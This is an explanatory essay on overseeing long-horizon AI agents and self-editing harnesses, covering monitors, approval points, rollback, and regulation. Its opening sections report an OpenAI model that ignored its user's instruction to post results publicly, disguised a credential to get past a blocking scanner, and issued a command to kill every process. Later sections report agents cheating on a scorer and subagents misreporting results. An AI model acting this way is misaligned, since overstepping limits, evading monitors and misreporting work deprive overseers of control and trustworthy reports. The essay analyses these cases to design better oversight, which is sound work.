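OpenAI had already withdrawn a model from internal use once in 2026. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July that year, describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying to get past it.

In one incident, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its user had told it to post results only to OpenAI's internal Slack. The contest's instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a public site, and the model spent an hour getting past a restriction to do so. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cite it.

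In the other incident, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the server that scored them. A scanner detected a login credential and blocked the attempt, and the model then disguised the credential so that the scanner no longer recognised it. Preparing text, running a script and contacting a server can each be permissible, so OpenAI concludes that the monitor must assess what outcome the whole sequence is working towards.

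Checking each action separately fails here because the check doesn't cover the refusal of the same request ten steps earlier, so it can't identify the new action as a second attempt. A reviewer who approves harness edits one at a time could likewise miss a pair in which one edit adds a harmless-looking option and a later one switches it on.

The second incident is an imperfect example, though, because the model openly wrote, in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was getting around the scanner. A monitor that read those comments might have caught the attempt from a single step. The existing controls therefore failed partly because of what they checked, and only partly because of how much of the sequence they covered.

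OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reads the session as it develops. The monitor can stop the model and alert the user, who can resume the work if the alarm was false. OpenAI also trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions, wrote new tests based on the incidents and made it easier for users to see what the model had done.

To test the safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small number of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new system caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only low-severity ones, but it gives no catch rate. The test also resembles scoring a system on the examples used to develop it, since similar incidents had guided the design of the safeguards. In addition, the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour when replayed.

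OpenAI made the severity judgement itself. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command to stop every process on its machine that it had permission to stop. The command did no harm because, by luck, it timed out before it ran.

OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since, but that claim depends on what the monitor can detect. OpenAI made the claim a week after the attack on Hugging Face, which it had taken a week to notice. That attack took place in an evaluation, not in this internal deployment.

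### Research that the original authors rejected

OpenAI's monitor looked for rule violations, but even when an agent breaks no rule, a reviewer must decide whether its work is any good. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026) tested this with two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. They gave an agent the central question of each paper, six days and $3,000 of model credits, then asked the original authors to review what it wrote.

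One paper was about the personalities of language models, and the other was about a way to detect when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate. Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in a harness they did not edit. They debugged rented hardware, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The original authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper on tabular data, found that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, got poor results and concluded that no such signal could work well. He also recognised the agent's proposed detector as either an existing method or part of another one, and noticed that the main text and the appendix described different procedures. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, found that the agent had trained a model on text typical of a trait and then measured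 the trait by counting typical words, which could make the agent's control of the trait look better than it was.

The automatic reviewers had raised many of the same objections. One pointed out that the failure of six hand-designed statistics did not prove that nothing would work. But the reviewers listed fatal flaws like this alongside many minor ones, and the agents responded to all of them in the same way, mostly by adding caveats. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, but it usually returned only a "weak reject". One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports.

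The experts therefore contributed mainly by recognising which faults were fatal. Anyone who has a model audit a harness change will need to do the same, because a list of 20 findings doesn't show which one makes the score meaningless. The experiment can't show whether the automatic reviewers recognise good research, since both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done as well.

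Kirgis and colleagues also examined the raw model calls and all the code that the agents had saved. They found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a better result. Subagents had invented or misreported results five times. The coordinating agent, which had been told to check their work, caught each error before the final draft. One agent had saved an access token in its repository.

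The logs were especially useful for finding when the work went wrong. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. The agent on the tabular question had rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left, and never tried a new direction. Both agents used less than half of their model credits. A reviewer could not have learned this from the finished papers alone.

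The closest thing to harness editing in any of the four cases happened before these runs. The researchers gave Claude Fable 5 the logs of two pilot runs and asked it to improve the harness. It made broad changes based on a single example and swapped rules in and out, and the researchers judged that none of this addressed the underlying problems. They tried this only once, without repeated rounds of testing and selection.

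Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers had already answered the questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. Members of the core team also disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Another run on the tabular question, with GPT-5.6 Sol in its own company's harness, had most of the same faults, so the choice of model or harness is less likely to explain the result.

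### Research with a score to check

Agents do better when they can use a benchmark to check whether they are succeeding. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program, agents looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in a language model, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. They proposed training methods and data, aiming to improve several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving the model's general ability. This is close to an optimisation run, except that the agents were changing a model's weights rather than a harness.

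The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in multi-turn audits of the model's behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. A method that only taught the model to recognise one benchmark's questions would probably have failed in open conversation. Someone would still need to compare the agents' training data with the test material, because any overlap could raise the scores even if the method were no better.

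Twenty-eight experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse than the agents' best. But each researcher had only one attempt, which was compared with the best of the agents' results. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not help them.

None of these tests can easily distinguish a model that deceives less from one that has learned to hide its deception in situations that resemble tests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that many alignment research tasks have no clear measure of success, and that automated work on them could look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. The authors expect this even if no agent sabotages the work. The success of the Fellows' experiment doesn't answer this argument, because benchmarks already measure the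 ten failures it involved.

### What the records could answer

| Case | Established | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Which models took part, what they did and roughly when | How training produced the behaviour, and whether subtler false entries exist |
| OpenAI's long-running model | Which restrictions it broke and how | How many violations the new monitor misses in ordinary use |
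| Unpublished research questions | When the agents abandoned their ideas and what they spent | Why they did not start again |
| Automated alignment research | Better scores on tests outside the optimisation | Whether behaviour improved where no test looks |

Even the timing of actions in the Hugging Face attack took work to establish. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so METR estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In about 139,000 test cases, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. METR also found that many agents had stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, but METR could not explain why. If a run recorded the time and harness version with every action, reviewers would not need to do this reconstruction.

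The motive that agents in the attack gave most often in their written reasoning was wanting to learn how the scorer worked. Such statements may be incomplete, and they don't explain why training produced agents that acted on those motives. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's proposal that companies log such incidents systematically and examine how the motives arose in the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. Even complete logs may not establish the cause, since Kirgis and colleagues had full records of their agents and still disagreed among themselves about whether it was a lack of creativity, poor judgement or an inability to let go of an early idea.

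Investigators can use experiments to test possible causes they find in a log. METR could not rerun the main model without impossible tasks to see whether the cheating stopped, because OpenAI had made the model inaccessible. A reviewer of an optimisation run can remove one edit and rerun the same tasks if the developer still offers the same model.

Investigators need a second, independent record to find out whether anything is missing from the first. METR could estimate the gaps in its transcripts only because the message board had kept its own copy of what the agents wrote. For an optimisation run, the model provider's bill could serve as the second record. If it lists more calls than the traces contain, the traces are incomplete.

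## Where should a run stop for human approval?

Approval points can prevent failures that good records would only help investigators explain afterward. But each stop takes time, and people who have to approve too many changes no longer read them carefully.

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of agent design, describes three common patterns of human oversight. The agent can ask before each consequential action, show its results before it continues, or run freely until a risk signal stops it. An optimisation run can combine these patterns at five moments.

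| Approval point | What it protects | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first iteration | Evaluator, permissions, starting harness | Can't cover edits that nobody foresees | One system uses it, with no comparison run |
| At fixed intervals | The harness as a whole, against losses that build up | Reading and waiting time | No test with human reviewers |
| When a change touches a protected part | Permissions, scoring, logs, review rules | Needs reliable detection of such changes | Proposed, and built but unused in one system |
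| When behaviour or cost leaves a set range | Safety, budget | False alarms, extra tests at each iteration | Tested only as an automatic gate |
| Before deployment | Users of the final harness | May come too late to save the run's work | No comparison in any of these designs |

The same review describes the agent's level of autonomy as a configurable parameter of the harness. In an optimisation run, the system edits the harness, so the approval settings must be stored outside the files it can edit. Otherwise the system could remove its own approval points.

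### Approving the starting harness

*SkillOpt-Lite* (Shen, Li and Zhang, 2026) describes HarnessOpt, which stops for human approval once, before the automatic rounds begin. It first runs the initial harness on all the training tasks. A diagnostic agent then searches the logs for weaknesses that recur across tasks, such as a missing tool, and writes a proposal without editing any code. The proposal ends with three decisions about whether to add memory, whether to add tools, and how to structure the control flow. The user sees the proposal in the code editor and must approve it before HarnessOpt changes the harness.

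The later rounds run without the user, under three restrictions. The model may edit only the scripts around the agent; task instructions and internal settings are read-only. A new version must compile and pass a quick test on a sample of five before it runs on the full validation set, in a sandbox. Every edit must be reversible through Git, and each significant edit gets its own off switch. If an edit improves accuracy by less than a margin for noise, the system keeps it only if secondary measures also improve.

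On SpreadsheetBench, a set of spreadsheet tasks, HarnessOpt raised GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy from 66.2% with optimised instructions alone to 77.6%. Yifei Shen and colleagues did not run the system without human approval, so we can't tell what the approval contributed. They tested harness editing only on this benchmark, and their sample command specifies only two rounds, so the results provide little evidence about whether one approval is enough for 100 rounds.

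The proposal the user approves covers the agent's design. Before a long run, a reviewer should also check the evaluator, tasks, permissions and spending limit, since a mistake in any of them would affect every iteration.

### Changes that should always wait

Hangfan Zhang and colleagues, who developed Self-Harness, acknowledge that higher-stakes changes would need a stronger gate than its rule on pass counts. Fu and colleagues propose in their survey that a person approve changes to permissions, network access, credentials, deployment or the requirements for human review before they take effect.

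Shah and Kathrotia propose a stricter limit, that the editable harness must never control its own permissions, grading or audit logs, and that a new version must never give itself broader access than its parent had. The two proposals are compatible as long as only a person outside the run can grant new access. Neither has been tested directly. Shah and Kathrotia graded their agents outside the sandbox, but did not compare this with a setup where the agents could reach the grader.

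Their experiment does show why a written rule is not enough. One method they tested added instructions that forbade the agent to finish with an empty or untested change. Yet on 20 tasks from an unfamiliar project, the number of runs that ended this way rose from three to six. The numbers are small, but the rule didn't stop the agent. AHE's read-only limits have the same weakness if only the proposer's prompt enforces them.

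An operating system can reliably refuse to overwrite a protected file, but it can't recognise a harmful instruction in a memory file that the run is allowed to edit. Shah and Kathrotia recommend recording the source of each memory entry and treating the entry as untrusted. This helps a reviewer trace a bad entry but doesn't block it in advance.

### Stopping when behaviour or cost changes

An edit can greatly increase an agent's token use without changing any protected part. Shah and Kathrotia updated four parts of a harness one at a time, with a limit of 110,000 tokens per task. The automatic gate accepted three of the edits and rejected the fourth, which had raised the agent's limit from 12 turns to 18. That edit sharply improved accuracy on the development tasks, but the gate rejected it because validation accuracy fell and token use exceeded the limit.

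The gated harness solved 16 of 40 held-out tasks and used about 47,000 tokens per task. A complete rewrite without the gate solved 17 and used about 452,000. The comparison doesn't isolate the gate's effect, because the gated method also changed one part at a time and used 100 trial runs instead of 24. But it shows that a limit on token use can stop a wasteful edit with little or no loss of accuracy. In a run with human oversight, the system could ask the user to approve an edit that exceeds the limit instead of rejecting it, since the user may be willing to pay more for better results.

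A drop in the accuracy of the proposer's forecasts can be another warning. *HarnessX* (Darwin Agent Team, 2026) describes a run on simulated household tasks in which the share of predicted changes that came true fell from 80% in round 3 to zero in round 7. By then, the run had made most of the gains it could get from editing prompts. A person who paused it at that point might have ended it or directed it to another part of the harness.

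These triggers depend on tests that run. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) reports 16 runs in which an agent proposed 2,306 rules for its own harness. The automatic gate promoted 1,244 and retired the rest. But it retired none in the four runs on Terminal-Bench, because the system couldn't replay those tasks without rebuilding their environments. In a set of simulated airline tasks, a mismatch of units ended many replays before they reached the behaviour in question. If a test is missing or incomplete, the edit should go to a person instead of passing by default.

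### Why automatic gates still need scheduled reviews

The automatic gate in HarnessX rejects an edit if even one previously solved task fails, but it counts a task as solved if either of two attempts succeeds. If an edit lowers the chance of success on one task from 90% to 60%, the chance of at least one success in two attempts falls only from 99% to 84%, so the gate will usually miss the loss.

Small losses of this kind accumulated in a HarnessX run on simulated telecoms customer service. The run added reminders to the harness in five consecutive rounds. The score rose from 89.5% to 100%, then slipped to 94.7% as the reminders began to conflict. A reviewing model identified all five edits as the same kind but approved a sixth, after which the score fell to 80.7%. It approved the sixth edit because earlier predictions had mostly come true and the gate had recorded no regressions.

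The run repaired itself within two rounds by replacing the pile of reminders, so it didn't strictly need a person. A run on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants, did not recover. Its score peaked at 73.8% in round 4 and ended at 49.5% after 15 rounds. A person who compared round 10 with round 4 would probably have noticed the decline. When the team instead kept separate harnesses for different groups of tasks, the run ended at its best score, 87.4%. A better design can therefore also reduce the need for stops. All these scores come from the tasks the runs optimised on.

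HarnessX can require human approval for edits above a chosen level of risk, but the team did not use this feature in its experiments. The feature might not have prevented the telecoms failure, since a reviewer would probably have rated each reminder low-risk. In a scheduled review, a person would have seen all the reminders together.

### A policy for 100 iterations

The following policy is an untested illustration that combines the five approval points. A person approves the starting conditions and reviews the run every 20 iterations. Between reviews, fixed code sorts the edits by the files and permissions they affect, without relying on the proposer's description.

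| Kind of edit | What happens |
|---|---|
| Prompts, memory, and tools that stay within existing permissions | Takes effect if it passes the automatic tests |
| New network access, credentials or packages from outside | Waits for approval |
| Code that selects versions or writes later edits | Waits for the next scheduled review |
| Evaluator, audit logs, approval rules | The run cannot edit them |
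| Any edit that raises cost per task by more than half, or lowers the refusal rate by more than five points | Stops the run |

Suppose iteration 8 rewords a prompt. The new version passes its tests and takes effect without human approval. At iteration 23, the proposer writes a tool that needs network access. The edit waits for review, and the run continues from version 22. If the reviewer rejects it, the run loses only that edit, because no later change depends on it.

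*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends showing the reviewer what the agent wants to do, why, what will change and how to undo it. For the network tool, the reviewer would see the exact code, the addresses it would contact and the failures that led the agent to propose it. The reviewer should also see test results from a sandbox, because the agent's explanation may be wrong.

At iteration 34, the cost per task rises to 1.6 times that of the last approved version, and the run stops. After finding that the agent now checks every answer three times, the reviewer decides the gain isn't worth the money and returns the run to version 33.

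The scheduled reviews cover the whole harness. At iteration 60, the reviewer compares version 60 with the original and with version 40, the last one a person approved. The reviewer also looks through the list of edits, because the comparison would not show an edit that was later reversed. Safety tests run on all three versions. The final held-out tasks stay unused until iteration 100, so that their results can't influence the run before the decision to deploy.

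If the reviewer finds a harmful edit from iteration 47, the simplest remedy is to return to version 40, which discards 20 iterations. If the reviewer has also checked iterations 41 to 46, the run can restart from version 46 and lose only 14. At AHE's pace of about three hours per iteration, that is 42 hours of work instead of 60. The system could propose the 13 later edits again, but it would have to retest each of them, because they may have depended on the harmful one.

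A Git rollback restores only files. It doesn't recall an e-mail an agent has sent or remove notes the system keeps outside the harness folder. In a system with an archive, the reviewer must also look for the edit in other branches. HyperAgents' meta agent can read every stored version, so it could copy the same idea back in after the rollback. The reviewer has to remove the affected versions from the archive, or at least block the run from using them.

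### Choosing the interval

The choice of 20 iterations depends on how long a review takes and how often the run produces a harmful edit. Suppose each review delays the run by c iterations, and each iteration has a small chance p of adding a harmful edit that the next review finds. With a review every m iterations, a rollback discards on average (m + 1)/2 iterations, including the one with the edit. The expected loss per iteration is then roughly

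L(m) = c/m + p(m + 1)/2

which is smallest at

m = √(2c/p)

If a review takes as long as four iterations, or about 12 hours at AHE's pace, and 2% of iterations add a harmful edit, the best interval between reviews is √(8/0.02) = 20 iterations. Over 100 iterations, a run reviewed at this interval loses the equivalent of about 41 iterations to delays and discarded work. It would lose about 51 with reviews every ten iterations and about 59 with reviews every 50.

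These figures are rough because the formula assumes that the reviewer finds every harmful edit, and it counts some discarded work twice when an interval contains more than one harmful edit. The formula also measures only lost time. An edit that could expose customers' data may do its damage long before the next review, even if the interval is well chosen, so it has to wait for approval before it takes effect.

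### Does a frozen improvement procedure give up too much?

A frozen evaluator keeps scores from different iterations comparable, and a frozen improvement procedure spares the reviewer from judging what kinds of edits a new procedure will write. A serious objection to fixing so much in advance is that a system that can't change its procedure may improve less. Jenny Zhang and colleagues compared three arrangements on two jobs, with five runs of each. The table gives median scores on held-out tests.

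| Improvement procedure | Predicting paper acceptance | Designing robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| The simple initial one, frozen | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Fixed, but customised by people for these jobs | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Editable (HyperAgents) | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The editable procedure clearly beat the frozen initial one, although part of the gap in the first column comes from the starting agent's failure to answer in the required format. The editable procedure's lead over the customised one was not statistically significant, though five runs are too few to rule out a real difference. On coding, the original Darwin Gödel Machine, which uses a fixed procedure that people wrote for coding, did about as well as HyperAgents. The case for an editable procedure is therefore strongest where nobody has the time or knowledge to write a good fixed one.

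HyperAgents kept its evaluation fixed throughout these experiments, so the results don't support letting a run edit its evaluator. A reviewer can allow a run to edit its procedure while keeping the evaluator frozen.

The policy above lets the procedure change, but only at scheduled reviews. A reviewer could test a proposed procedure by freezing the component that writes the edits, as Zhang and colleagues did in their mathematics-grading experiment. The reviewer could then run the old and new procedures for ten iterations each from the same harness and compare their gains. Because scores are noisy, the test would need several repetitions, so it is practical only for a few proposed changes per run.

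If someone finds a fault in the evaluator, a person should pause the run, correct the fault and rescore every stored version that the run might still use. Similarly, Shah and Kathrotia warn that when safety rules become stricter during a run, an unsafe older version can survive in the archive because it still has its score from before the change.

### Will people still pay attention?

More stops can also make each one less useful. In the *Self-Healing Harness* runs, the gate promoted an average of 78 rules per run. A person who had to approve each rule would face a long series of requests, and Anthropic's testers became less likely to notice a dangerous command during a similar series. Requiring these approvals would make the run longer and might make it hardly any safer.

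*The Hitchhiker's Guide* divides actions into those that go ahead automatically, those that go ahead with a notice and a way to undo them, and those that must wait for approval. It also recommends presenting related requests together. Grouping harness edits also lets the reviewer see how they interact.

The guide suggests considering automatic approval for actions that users always approve, but this is riskier when a run edits its own tools and prompts. A reviewer may approve every edit of one type because the edits are harmless, or because the reviewer no longer reads them. A team could find out which by occasionally inserting a test edit that the reviewer should reject. The guide also allows an agent to proceed with a safe default when nobody answers. In an optimisation run, the safe default is to continue without the pending edit.

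A run can still deliver some useful work while it waits for approval. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* separates choosing a harness from choosing its output. For software repairs, the system keeps the best repair found so far, even if the harness that produced it has not passed the gate. The user can take the repair before the harness passes, but someone still has to check the repair.

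### Legal approval for future changes

Since December 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve some changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. The FDA can authorise a predetermined change control plan as part of its decision on the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application for each one.

The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, first finalized in December 2024, recommends that a manufacturer's plan for changing a device describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. It recommends that the plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. A significant change outside the plan generally needs a new application.

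The 100-iteration policy's list of edits that take effect automatically works like a change control plan, but it is much broader. A change control plan could cover new values for a retry limit within a tested range, but it could hardly cover whatever improvements a model might propose, which are the purpose of an optimisation run. The FDA's rules also apply only to medical devices, so for most harnesses they are an example to follow, not a legal duty.

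The EU's AI Act has a comparable provision for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after any substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes that the provider specified and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. The article doesn't specify whether a fixed model with a self-editing harness "continues to learn", so a provider can't assume the exemption applies.

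Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be capable of logging events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help identify a substantial modification. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system while it is in use, and override or stop it. It also mentions the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Neither article requires a person to approve every change.

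These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

Even then, the Act will not cover most research, testing and development before a system reaches the market. A company could complete all 100 iterations internally and face these duties only when it released the harness for a high-risk use. If the harness kept editing itself after release, the company would have to check whether its documented plan covered each change.

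### Making the case for continuing

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases before frontier training runs continue. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough under stated conditions. A scheduled review of a harness could use the same approach. At iteration 60, the developer would have to show that no edit had widened the agent's access, that the agent refused harmful requests as often as the original did, and that restoring version 40 would work.

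Requiring a safety case would keep the run stopped until the developer has given good reasons to restart it. In an ordinary review, the run continues unless the reviewer finds a problem, so a hurried reviewer will usually let it continue even when the evidence is thin. However, the developer usually wants the run to go on, and a well-written safety case can rest on poor tests. The reviewer therefore needs access to the harness, the logs and the test results, and enough time to repeat the most important tests.
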